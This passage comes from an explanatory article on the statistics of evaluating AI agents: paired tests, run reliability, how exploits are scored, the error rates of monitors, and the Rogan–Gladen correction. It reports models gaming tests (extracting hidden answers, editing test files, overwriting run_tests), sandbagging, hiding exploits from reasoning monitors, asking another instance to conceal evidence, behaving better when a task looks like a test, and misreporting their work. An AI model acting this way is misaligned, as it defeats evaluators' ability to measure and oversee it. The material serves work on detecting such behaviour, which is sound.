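For two agents like the one above, with r = 0.8, running one episode on each of 100 tasks gives a standard error of the difference of 7.1 points unpaired and 5.1 paired. An unpaired comparison would need 193 tasks to match the paired one, so pairing saves nearly half the episodes. Pairing also makes repeating each task more useful, because it removes much of the variance between tasks. Five episodes per task reduce the standard error to 5.8 points unpaired and 3.2 paired. A paired comparison on 500 tasks with one episode each would do better still, at 2.3.

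Miller works through a similar case with 198 questions, where sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. The calculation mistakenly uses ω² = 1/9, but two variances of 1/12 and a covariance of 1/24 give ω² = 1/12. The correct figures are 12.9 and 6.8 points, so repetition helps slightly more than Miller says.

Measurements on real models show the same pattern. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models must differ by about 12 points for an unpaired comparison of single attempts to reach significance. Either pairing or averaging over many attempts lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang also found that, with one attempt per task, the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to √(p(1−p)/T), the standard error of one model's score. For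 two agents near 50% on 500 tasks, that is 2.2 points, so a gap of less than about 4.4 points between single full runs is not convincing evidence that one agent is better.

Whether nine full runs are enough to detect a 2-point gain therefore depends on how similar the agents are. On a fixed set of tasks, nine runs are enough for any two agents with σ = 1.5. On new tasks, comparing two agents with the example's ω² of 0.06 on a 500-task benchmark leaves a standard error of at least 1.1 points, however many runs are made, so gains smaller than 3.1 points can't be detected reliably. Two versions of one agent are much easier to compare. When Wang used SWE-bench Verified to examine two agents trained from the same starting model, the part of the standard error due to tasks was about a sixth of the part due to single attempts. At that ratio, nine runs of each agent would detect a 2-point gain on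 new tasks 72% of the time, close to the intended 80%.

For single pass/fail episodes, the standard paired method is *McNemar's test*, which looks only at the tasks that one agent passed and the other failed. Suppose that, of 100 tasks, both agents pass 60 and fail 28, the first alone passes 8, and the second alone passes 4. If the agents are equally good, either one is equally likely to be the one that passed each of those 12 tasks, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 4 happens 39% of the time. The split would have to be at least 10 to 2 to be significant at the 5% level. The exact version of the test uses the binomial distribution, so it also works on the small benchmarks for which Bowyer and colleagues reject the normal formula.

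McNemar's test is invalid if the evaluator enters repeats of a task as separate tasks. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) considers the extreme case in which every rerun gives the same results. If one agent alone solved 8 tasks and the other alone solved 4, entering five identical runs of each task would turn those counts into 40 and 20. The p-value would fall from 39% to about 1% without any new information. Averaging each agent's episodes on each task and then comparing the averages avoids this problem.

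Pairing also requires the task to be identical for both agents, including the state of the files, the tools, the time limit and the scoring. Jarmak describes discarding a planned paired analysis because one agent would have received a modified copy of the code repository and the other the original, even though the tasks had the same names.

A paired comparison sometimes needs only part of a benchmark. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed published results for many pairs of agents to find the smallest share of tasks that reproduced the full benchmark's result on which agent was better. The share had to keep wrong results to 5% and leave at most a quarter of the comparisons undecided. The smallest share that met both limits was 15% on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, 25% on the customer-service benchmark tau-bench, and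 90% on SWE-bench Verified. Huang treats the full benchmark's result as correct, even when it depends on a single task. Scores vary between full runs, so some of those results would probably change if the agents ran the benchmark again. The percentages therefore show how many tasks are needed to reproduce the published result, which may not identify the better agent.

### The reliability of a single run

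In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on four scientific tasks, such as predicting how RNA molecules fold. They compared 432 configurations, varying the model, the time limit, the information in the prompt and two other settings, and ran each one five times on every task. In 42% of cases, the same configuration finished in time in some of its five runs and ran out of time in others.

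They summarise the noise with the *reliability* of a single run, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between configurations. On the three tasks where they could measure it on a common scale, it was 0.39 for all completed episodes and 0.46 for those that made a genuine attempt. Averaging n runs raises a reliability of R to

nR/(1 + (n − 1)R),

a result known as the Spearman–Brown formula. Reaching the customary target of 0.8 takes about five runs per configuration among genuine attempts and six or seven among all completed ones.

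Reliability and within-task correlation both divide the variance between groups by the total variance. Within-task correlation groups one agent's episodes by task, while reliability groups the episodes on one task by configuration. Ten copies of the same agent might have a within-task correlation of 0.74, but their reliability would be zero because there are no real differences between them. When reliability is high, one run of each configuration provides much of the information needed to rank them, whereas a high within-task correlation means that more runs on the same tasks add little information about how the agent would perform on new ones.

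Reliability also depends on which configurations are being compared. On an astronomy quiz, nearly all of Wiedmann and colleagues' configurations relied on the same weak specialist model and got similar scores. The reliability among genuine attempts was only 0.07, and reaching 0.8 would take 54 runs. Even at 0.8, if scores are normally distributed, about 15% of randomly chosen pairs would be ranked in the wrong order. Five runs are therefore reasonable for ranking a varied set of agents, but they may be far too few for choosing between two similar ones.

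### Choosing an agent for one task

Comparing agents is hardest for a team that needs them for only one task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They scored each new program by how often it ranked a late flight above a punctual one, using a million flights that the agents never saw. They tested three scaffolds with two models each, and each of the six pairings attempted the task 52 times. Among attempts that followed the rules, the pairings' average scores differed by at most 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation of 0.0107 within one pairing.

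The weaker of two scaffolds on the same model came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time when each was averaged over three episodes. Switching to a larger model improved the average by 0.0091, but the smaller model still won 28% of single-episode comparisons. Detecting that upgrade with 80% power would take about 21 episodes per model. Telling two scaffolds apart would take 39 on the larger model and 113 on the smaller one.

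These counts come from essentially the same formula as the nine runs on SWE-bench Verified. They are higher because the differences are smaller relative to the scatter: 0.9 standard deviations for the upgrade and 0.4 to 0.6 for the scaffolds, against 1.3 for a 2-point gain when σ is 1.5 points. A full run on 500 tasks also averages out much of the luck in single episodes, which a run on one task can't do. The counts for the scaffolds are probably too low, since they use the widest gap observed on each model. On flights from a later year, the gain from the upgrade was only 0.44 standard deviations, which would take about 83 episodes per model to detect. The six pairings also imply a single-run reliability of only about 0.09, compared with 0.39 to 0.46 in the experiments by Wiedmann and colleagues, which covered far more varied configurations.

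Ten of the 312 episodes, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the task's data rules, for example by training on the file reserved for evaluation. Keeping these ten in the data raises the typical standard deviation from 0.0107 to 0.0133, so detecting a given difference requires about 50% more episodes.

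## Telling a genuine success from an exploit

How evaluators score exploits can change a result more than any number of extra episodes. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on a suite of software tasks before the model's release. METR detected exploits more often with Sol than with any public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Depending on how it scored such episodes, METR estimated the model's ability from the same data at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours.

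These figures are *50% time horizons*. The time horizon is the length of task at which METR expects an agent to succeed half the time, and length means the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the procedure is to run six episodes per task and fit a logistic curve to the results. The probability that the agent solves a task of t hours is then

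p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵝ),

where h is the time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the probability is one half. The curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, though the assumption holds fairly well elsewhere. For a strong agent there is a bigger problem. Its time horizon depends mostly on the longest tasks in the suite, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

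### Three ways to score an exploit

METR's standard rule counts exploits as failures, as the clean success rate does. For Sol, this gives 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. The rule can understate capability because agents sometimes exploit tasks they could have solved honestly, as when Gemini tampered with test.py even though its solution was correct.

Counting exploits as successes assumes that the agent could have solved those tasks legitimately. The estimate then rises from 11.3 hours to more than 270, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The scoring rule alone therefore determines whether Sol looks ordinary for its time or far ahead of Opus 4.6.

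Discarding the exploited episodes assumes that they would otherwise have turned out like the remaining episodes on tasks of similar length. It also removes data where they are most needed. METR had no episodes left for several of its informative long tasks, so every usable episode on those tasks must have contained an exploit. METR then had to extrapolate the curve from the other tasks. The resulting estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work.

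The running example has the same problem on a smaller scale. The agent's clean success rate was 55% and its recorded score was 70%. Discarding the four episodes that contained exploits gives 11 of 16, or 69%. If we assume nothing about how those four would have gone without exploits, the agent's honest score could have been anything from 11 to 15 of 20.

METR considers none of its three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond existing models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is METR's next assessment of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended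 tasks. Longer tasks supply data where Sol's estimate had almost none, but they only help if enough episodes on them are free of exploits.

### Four ways to label an episode

All three scoring rules treat the labels as correct. To produce its labels, METR uses language models, keyword searches and staff to flag suspicious episodes, then has several people review the flagged ones and settle the scores. Gabor and colleagues compared the main methods on 145 EvilGenie programming problems with sound tests and nine with faulty ones.

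*Held-out tests* are test cases that the agent never sees. Gabor and colleagues withheld 30% of the cases for each problem, up to ten. A solution with hard-coded answers should pass the visible cases and fail the hidden ones. On the 145 sound problems, the published percentages for three agents work out to nine submissions with this pattern. Only two were exploits. Four were honest solutions with a flaw, such as a missed edge case, and three were heuristics that worked on many inputs without solving the problem. Three other exploits didn't show the pattern. Two of them failed the visible tests, and the third was Gemini's correct solution with the altered test.py.

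*File-edit detection* checks whether the agent changed the test files. It caught the altered test.py, but it also flagged six episodes in which Gemini had deleted the script and submitted a correct solution. Gabor and colleagues suspect that Gemini learned to clean up after itself in training. The method cannot detect hard-coded answers, because they leave the test files unchanged.

Model judges did best. Each judge received the problem statement and the agent's final solution, and classified the solution as reward hacking, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. On the sound problems, GPT-4.1 and an older Claude Sonnet made no errors, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. On the faulty problems, every judge made three or four errors in 18 submissions, although the correct label was debatable for many of these.

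The evidence for the judges is weaker than the error counts suggest. A monitor's *sensitivity* is the probability that it flags an episode containing an exploit, and its *specificity* is the probability that it leaves a clean episode unflagged. The comparison covered 308 submissions, enough to estimate specificity well. But Gabor and colleagues count only 12 exploits among them, and their rates for each agent imply that just four came from sound problems. A judge that catches all four could still have a true sensitivity of 40%.

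*Human reading* was the standard for judging the other methods. The reviewers read 27 cases, nearly all flagged by an automated method, and spot-checked some of the rest. Any exploit that both the automated methods and the spot checks missed was counted as a clean episode, so the measured sensitivities are upper limits.

Checking only the episodes that passed saves effort and is enough to correct a recorded score, but it gives the wrong exploit rate. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), one model exploited the task in 20% of the passing episodes that the researchers could assess and 10.9% of the failing ones. The other models exploited more often when they failed.

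### How far sensitivity depends on the exploit

Judges do much worse on some other material. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model the task description, the agent's trajectory (its record of actions and outputs) and the outcome, but no records from the host computer. The model missed 65% of the exploits and flagged 62.5% of the clean episodes, which is worse than guessing. The sample was small and came from only 26 tasks. Still, a trajectory may show what the agent attempted without showing whether the attempt affected the score, while a hard-coded answer is visible in the code.

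Honest failures are another source of error. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a task in which an agent matches orders to delivery records. The agent can raise its visible score by dropping orders from the list or marking them complete without doing the work. To label an episode, Kezendirane replayed it, undid the manipulation in the final state and checked whether the score fell. In 60 episodes, a small agent made 14 exploit attempts and failed honestly 35 times.

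| Monitor | Exploits caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first prompt | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second prompt | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, second prompt | 9 | 1 |
| Rule-based check | 14 | 1 |

Changing the small monitor's prompt mostly traded one kind of error for the other. Changing a threshold has a similar effect. The judge in *RH-Detect* (2026) gives a probability from 0 to 100 that an episode contains reward hacking, and a lower cut-off catches more exploits but raises more false alarms. The larger monitor improved the trade-off between the two errors. The rule-based check did best, but it implements nearly the same definitions that Kezendirane used for the labels, so its score is little evidence of how well it would detect exploits nobody has defined.

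Kezendirane also tested an exploit not mentioned in the rules or prompts, in which the agent padded the list with extra orders and completed those. Gemini flagged none of 30 such episodes, even though it usually described the action correctly. Sensitivity measured on known exploits can therefore greatly overstate sensitivity to new ones.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this problem in real evaluations of hacking skills, where an agent must find a hidden string in a simulated network without leaving the permitted area. Its monitor is a language model that reads the whole trajectory, including the agent's reasoning, and labels both individual actions and the episode. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many exploits it missed by testing it on ones that staff had found by hand. Every model in the analysis attempted an exploit at least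 some of the time.

The Institute describes its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some exploits. They are lower bounds only if the missed exploits outnumber the remaining false alarms. If 20% of episodes contain an exploit and the monitor catches 90% of them, it can wrongly flag up to 2.5% of the clean episodes before the reported rate exceeds the true one. If only 1% of episodes contain an exploit, that limit falls to 0.1%. The reported rates are therefore more likely to be lower bounds for models that exploit often.

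The Institute also asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models did not consistently acknowledge their exploits, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not conclusive either. Models often wrote nothing about an exploit before carrying it out, and Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the action in question. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

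The Institute therefore also has people review the transcripts behind its published capability results. Records from outside the transcript can also help. In one task that was impossible because of a configuration error, a model's attempt to reach the evaluation infrastructure set off a security alert.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect monitor

Suppose 1% of episodes contain an exploit, and a monitor has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Out of 10,000 episodes, 100 contain an exploit, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 clean episodes, or 198 false alarms. In total it flags 288 episodes, or 2.9%, and only 31% of those flags are correct. An evaluator who reported the flagged share as the exploit rate would overstate it almost threefold.

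With p for the true rate, Se for the sensitivity and Sp for the specificity, the expected share of flagged episodes is

q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp).

Solving for p gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p̂ = (q̂ + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

Here q̂ is the observed flagged share. In the example, (0.0288 − 0.02)/0.88 recovers the true rate of 1%. If the monitor flagged only 1.5% of episodes, the estimate would be −0.6%, which evaluators normally report as zero. The formula requires the monitor to do better than chance. For the judge in the BenchShield experiment, the denominator is negative, so a higher flagged share would lower the estimated exploit rate.

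The correction removes the bias but widens the interval. The standard error of the corrected rate is √(q(1−q)/n)/(Se + Sp − 1). With 1,000 episodes, it is 0.60 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for perfect labels. The normal formula, which is rough at such low rates, gives an interval from about 0% to 2.2%, compared with 0.4% to 1.6% for perfect labels. Matching the precision of perfect labels would take about 3.6 times as many episodes.

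This calculation treats the monitor's error rates as known exactly. If the evaluator measured sensitivity on n₁ exploits and specificity on n₀ clean episodes, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[q(1−q)/n + p²·Se(1−Se)/n₁ + (1−p)²·Sp(1−Sp)/n₀]/(Se + Sp − 1)².

With 50 exploits and 200 clean episodes, the standard error rises to 1.3 points, more than the exploit rate itself. Nearly all of the increase comes from uncertainty in the specificity. Even with unlimited new episodes, the standard error would stay at 1.1 points, because 200 clean episodes are too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 2% from one of 1% or 3%. For rare exploits, checking more clean episodes improves the estimate more than collecting more exploits does.

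Reading the flagged episodes is often a better use of time. In a sample of 1,000, the monitor would flag about 29, and careful readers would confirm about nine. Dividing the confirmed share of the sample by the sensitivity gives an estimate of 1% with a standard error of 0.33 points, almost as precise as an estimate from perfect labels. METR's two-step procedure has this advantage. The estimate no longer depends on the monitor's specificity, but it still depends on its sensitivity, and readers will not see exploits that the monitor cannot recognise.

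### A monitor that catches 98%

In November 2026, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reported that AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking in agent logs, but raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. The report appears to be based on a pilot study by Hall and Thompson (2026), *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, which repeated METR's earlier tests on a METR collection of human-labelled agent transcripts, with newer models as monitors. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean transcripts, the best monitors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

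Both parts of the OpenTools report can be true of a good monitor. A monitor with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 95% raises three false alarms for every two exploits it catches when about 3.3% of episodes contain an exploit. If only 1% did, 17% of its flags would be right. Rates in practice can be lower still. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for office work, reports an audit of 4,352 trajectories that confirmed four exploits, all from one task. On the same trajectories, a monitor with these error rates would raise about 217 false alarms to find those four.

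Hall and Thompson conclude that such monitors are unsuitable for catching nearly every case of misbehavior but extremely useful for estimating how common it is. Their usefulness for estimation, however, depends on the misbehavior being fairly common. At a true rate of 20%, correcting for the monitor's errors makes the interval from 1,000 episodes only about 14% wider than it would be with perfect labels. At 1%, the interval becomes two and a half times as wide, even if the evaluator knows the error rates exactly.

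The 98% also depends on which exploits people had found and labelled. In one labelled exploit, OpenAI's o3 edited the function that scored its work and wrote in its reasoning that every submission would now count as correct. All the monitors caught it. An agent that writes less openly about what it is doing is harder to judge, and monitors can accept an agent's account too readily. While investigating a security breach by OpenAI agents, METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to help read about 1,300 transcripts, and noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

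### Fewer exploits or better concealment

METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. A later model with far fewer visible faults could worry METR more, since it might have learned to evade detection. METR based this concern on incidents shared by OpenAI, which included attempts to get another instance of the model to conceal evidence, and on Sol's reasoning, which showed considerable awareness of the evaluation environment.

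A monitor with few false alarms flags about p·Se of all episodes, where p is the exploit rate and Se is the monitor's sensitivity. If the exploit rate is 10% and the sensitivity is 90%, it flags 9% of episodes. That share drops to 3% if the exploit rate falls by two thirds, but also if the exploit rate stays the same and the sensitivity falls to 30%, so we can't tell from the flags alone which of the two happened.

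In research published in March 2025, OpenAI described how a monitor can become less sensitive to exploits. In an experiment, it penalised a model during training when the model's written reasoning revealed a plan to exploit the task. The model continued to exploit the task, but its reasoning stopped revealing this. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have shown an improvement that had not happened. METR credits OpenAI for refraining from training against written reasoning, because such training pressures a model to conceal its intentions.

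The security company Gray Swan tests agents in 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a reward-hacking rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A gap that wide is unlikely to be chance, but Astra's lower rate could mean that it exploits less, that its exploits are harder to detect, or that it behaves better in situations that look like tests.

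An evaluator can check for concealment by remeasuring the monitor's sensitivity for each new model. One way is to instruct the model to exploit some tasks and count how many of those episodes the monitor flags. But instructed exploits may be easier to spot than those a model learned in training, so a high detection rate is only partly reassuring.

Evaluators can detect exploits without relying on a monitor by using tasks that nobody can solve honestly. A pass on such a task is an exploit, however well the agent conceals it. As NIST notes, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, and some leading models exploited them in a majority of cases. For solvable tasks, the evaluator can run the agent on one copy with a known loophole and on another with the loophole closed. The recorded scores should be about equal if the agent has stopped using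 the loophole, but the score on the first copy should remain higher if the agent has only become better at hiding its use.

Neither method shows whether an agent behaves well only when it recognises a test. To find out, the evaluator has to vary how much the situation looks like a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) used a task designed to tempt agents into taking a shortcut, and added one sentence to the prompt saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of episodes in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share only fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, so it cannot show how general the effect is.

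In a broader set of tempting tasks, peralice found almost no exploits by Fable 5.2 in most environments. In the few flagged episodes, the model had described its solutions as using numbers that differed from those in its code. These episodes at first looked like false alarms because the model's account of its work sounded honest. When peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary benchmark task with a known scoring flaw, the model exploited the flaw.

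## When variation between episodes is a sign of misbehavior

Reading transcripts takes time and monitors make mistakes, so evaluators would like to detect exploits from the scores alone. One argument is that a wide spread of scores is a sign of exploitation, because an agent that exploits a task in some episodes and attempts it honestly in others earns different scores for the two behaviours, which widens the spread.

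Inferring misbehavior from widely spread scores depends on three conditions. The agent must exploit the task only some of the time, because an agent that exploits it in every episode produces no mix of honest and exploited scores. The exploit must earn a clearly different score from honest work. And honest agents must be fairly consistent, or wide spreads will be common without any exploits. Suppose 10% of agents sometimes exploit a task, and 80% of these have widely spread scores, but so do 30% of the honest agents. Among 1,000 agents, 80 exploiters and 270 honest agents then have widely spread scores. A wide spread therefore raises the probability of exploitation from 10% to 23% (80 of 350), which justifies reading some transcripts but little more.

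### Pass/fail scores on a single task

If an agent passes a task with probability p, the variance of its score is p(1−p). The pass rate determines the variance, so the variance adds no information.

Suppose one agent never exploits the task and solves it in 70% of episodes. Another exploits it successfully in 40% of episodes and solves it honestly in half of the rest, so its pass rate is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, also 70%. Both agents' scores have a variance of 0.21. If the episodes are independent, each sequence of passes and failures has the same probability for both agents, so no test on the recorded scores can tell them apart, even with 20,000 episodes.

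An evaluator who runs several tasks can estimate the within-task correlation, but a high value only means that the agent repeats its behavior, whether or not that behavior is honest. Variation in pass counts between batches of episodes is more informative when it exceeds what the binomial formula predicts. It then suggests that the pass rate changed or that the episodes affected one another, perhaps because a server failed or an agent found files from an earlier episode.

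### Graded scores and dependable exploits

Many agent tasks have graded scores, such as the speed of a program or the share of steps completed. Suppose honest episodes have an average score of μ and a variance of s², exploits always score e, and the exploit rate is q. The variance of all scores is then

(1 − q)s² + q(1 − q)(e − μ)².

The first term comes from variation among honest episodes and shrinks as their share falls. The second comes from the difference between honest and exploiting episodes. It is largest when the agent exploits in half of its episodes and zero when it exploits in all or none of them.

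If honest scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and exploits score 1.0, the formula gives these results:

| Exploit rate | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| 91% | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| 95% | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

A standard deviation of 0.15 can come from an agent that exploits in 5% of episodes or from one that exploits in 91%. If an agent exploits in more than 96% of episodes, its scores vary less than an honest agent's. If the exploit's score is within one standard deviation of the average honest score, exploiting reduces the spread no matter how often the agent does it.

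Agents do learn exploits this dependable. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems where it could replace the run_tests() function, the same kind of loophole as in *SimHack*. Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09% of its solutions. In every training run they observed with the loophole open and no countermeasures, it learned to overwrite the tests within about 80 to 100 steps.

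On new problems, 79% of the trained models' solutions passed only tests the models had written themselves. Another 14% were correct but still included a replacement test function, bringing the exploit rate to about 93%. Models trained on the same problems with the loophole closed almost never exploited it.

The variance of the exploit label rose from about 0.001 before training to its maximum of 0.25 when the exploit rate passed 50%, then fell to about 0.065 when the rate reached 93%. If the models' own tests passed all the solutions that used the exploit, the recorded pass rate was also at least 93%. An evaluator who looked only at variance would have been most suspicious when about half the solutions used the exploit, and less suspicious as the exploit became more common after that.

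### Innocent causes of spread

Honest agents vary most on tasks at the edge of their ability, because the variance of a pass/fail result, p(1−p), is largest when the pass rate p is 50%. Their episodes also diverge early, as in the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues.

*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured spread where agents had little opportunity to tamper with the scoring. Agents carried out 106 office tasks in 23 business applications, such as accounting and project management programs. They could act only through a browser and had no access to the databases or the checking programs. The score for each task was the weighted share of checkpoints that the agent passed.

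For four models, the best score in three attempts was about 8 points higher than the score from one attempt. The best of three draws from a normal distribution is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, so this gain implies a standard deviation of 9 or 10 points between attempts at the same task. The example above assumed about the same variation between honest attempts. Shi and colleagues attribute many of the failures to unstable execution, stopping too early, and not recovering from small mistakes.

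A single mistake can greatly lower a score. In one task worth 33 points, Claude Opus 4.6 had to register a company as a customer in an accounting program. It also filled in the contact person's name, so the program created an individual customer instead. This mistake made it fail the customer checkpoint, worth one point, and four later checkpoints, worth nine points together. An agent that made this mistake in half its episodes could produce two clusters of scores 30 percentage points apart without exploiting anything.

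Time limits have a similar effect. Wiedmann and colleagues found that, depending on the task, 18% to 72% of configurations finished some of their five episodes but not others. They also counted an attempt as genuine only if it scored clearly above a trivial answer. 54% of completed episodes failed this test when agents had to estimate redshift, a measure related to distance, from images of galaxies, compared with less than 1% when they had to recognise a type of DNA sequence.

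Failed attempts explain only part of the spread, since single-run reliability was still low among genuine attempts. Configurations with higher scores varied less, so an agent's results may also become more consistent simply because the agent has improved.

In a further experiment, Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents a tool that scored their current answer against the reference solution. In 4.4% of episodes, the agent used the tool to search for the correct answer. Excluding those episodes barely changed the results, so exploitation can also occur without visibly affecting a summary of the scores.

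Faults in the test environment also add variation. Shi and colleagues restore every application to the same initial state before each task. Without this reset, an honest agent's score could depend on what the previous agent left behind.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Long tasks give all these causes more time to act. *The Hot Mess of AI* divides a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

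Bias is the error of the model's average behaviour, and variance is the scatter around that average. The researchers usually drew at least 30 samples per question from models released in 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini. For software repairs, they recorded which automated tests each solution passed and measured how far it was from passing all of them.

The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions also take longer, so difficulty could explain this. But when the researchers split the samples for each question at the median length, variance still made up a larger share of the error in the longer half, even though accuracy was about the same. A wide spread of results between episodes is therefore normal in long agent tasks. Larger models in the Qwen3 family made more consistent errors on easy questions,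 but their errors on the hardest ones seemed to become less consistent, although that trend was noisy.

Error-incoherence, the share of the error due to variance, is harder to interpret for pass/fail tests. If an agent passes a test with probability p, the squared bias is (1−p)² and the variance is p(1−p). They add up to 1−p, so error-incoherence on a single test equals the pass rate, p. For several tests, it is an average of their pass rates, weighted by how often the agent fails each one.

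Splitting error into bias and variance also doesn't separate exploits from honest failures. Suppose the evaluator scores solutions with hidden tests. An agent that hard-codes its answers in every episode fails the same tests each time, so its error is all bias. An agent that hard-codes them in half its episodes and solves the problem in the other half has an error-incoherence of 0.5. An honest agent that solves the problem half the time and otherwise submits a useless program has the same error-incoherence. If the evaluator uses only the visible tests, successful exploits count as correct and don't add to the error.

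The experiments in *The Hot Mess of AI* also provide little evidence about reward hacking. The researchers believed the goals in their tasks were well specified. They worried that a badly specified training goal would produce errors dominated by bias, because capable models would consistently pursue the wrong goal. The Qwen3-4B experiment is consistent with that concern. Instability in long tasks is therefore weak evidence of misbehavior, and stability is not evidence that an agent is behaving well.

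### How poorly small samples measure spread

Even where the spread would be informative, a few episodes hardly measure it. For normally distributed scores with an observed standard deviation of s, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from

s√((n−1)/χ²₀.₉₇₅) to s√((n−1)/χ²₀.₀₂₅),

where n is the number of episodes and the two χ² values are the points below which a chi-squared variable with n−1 degrees of freedom falls 97.5% and 2.5% of the time. With five episodes, these values are 11.14 and 0.484, so the interval runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. With 20 episodes it runs from 0.76 to 1.46 times the estimate, and with 100 from 0.88 to 1.16.

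If five episodes have a standard deviation of 0.15, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.43. That range includes both the honest agent in the example (0.10) and the one that exploits half the time (0.26).

The variance of a mixture is even harder to estimate, because the scores are not normally distributed. At an exploit rate of 5%, the rare high scores account for most of the variance, and 77% of five-episode samples contain none of them. Estimating this mixture's variance to a given precision takes about 2.6 times as many episodes as it would for a normal distribution.

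Ranking tasks by their observed spread is also risky. Suppose an honest agent has the same standard deviation on each of 100 tasks, and the evaluator runs five episodes per task. The task with the widest observed spread will typically seem almost twice as variable as it really is, and the one with the narrowest about a quarter as variable. An evaluator who investigated the tasks that seemed most variable would in effect be picking tasks at random.

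### Clusters, outliers and score gaps

The shape of the distribution can be more informative than its standard deviation. If the exploit rate in the example were 50%, a plot of 20 scores would show one group scattered around 0.5 and another at exactly 1.0. Such clusters are visible only if the behaviours earn different enough scores. Two equally common, bell-shaped groups with the same standard deviation have separate peaks only when their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. Each cluster also needs several episodes to be visible. At an exploit rate of 5%, a sample of 20 contains two or more exploits only 26% of the time.

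Clusters suggest the agent has two ways of handling the task, but one may just be a mistake rather than misbehavior, such as using the wrong customer type in the accounting program. Reading a few episodes from each cluster is usually the quickest way to tell which it is.

A single score above any plausible honest result is stronger evidence of misbehavior. The limit for honest results should come from outside the agent's own scores, such as the best human result or the shortest time in which a computer could read the data. In the flight-delay experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the seven highest scores all came from the ten episodes that broke the data rules. If breaking the rules had been unrelated to the score, the probability of this would have been about 2 in a trillion. The other three rule-breaking episodes had less remarkable scores, so a reviewer who read only the top episodes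 would have missed them. Trimming outliers before the analysis would have removed the clearest evidence.

Gaps between recorded and held-out scores are best examined episode by episode. Suppose the visible tests are slightly easier than the hidden ones, so an honest solution scores 3 points higher on them. In one of 20 episodes, the agent hard-codes its answers and passes every visible test and no hidden one. The average gap rises from 3 points to about 8, which could mean that the visible tests were easier than expected. But the gap is about 3 points in 19 of the episodes and 100 in the other. A large gap can still have an honest cause, because missing one edge case may make a solution fail several hidden tests.

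### Closing the loophole

None of these patterns needs to appear when an agent exploits a task every time. Comparing its scores with the loophole open and closed works much better. With σ₁ and σ₂ as the standard deviations on the two versions and δ as the drop in the average score, the number of episodes per version for 80% power is about

7.85(σ₁² + σ₂²)/δ².

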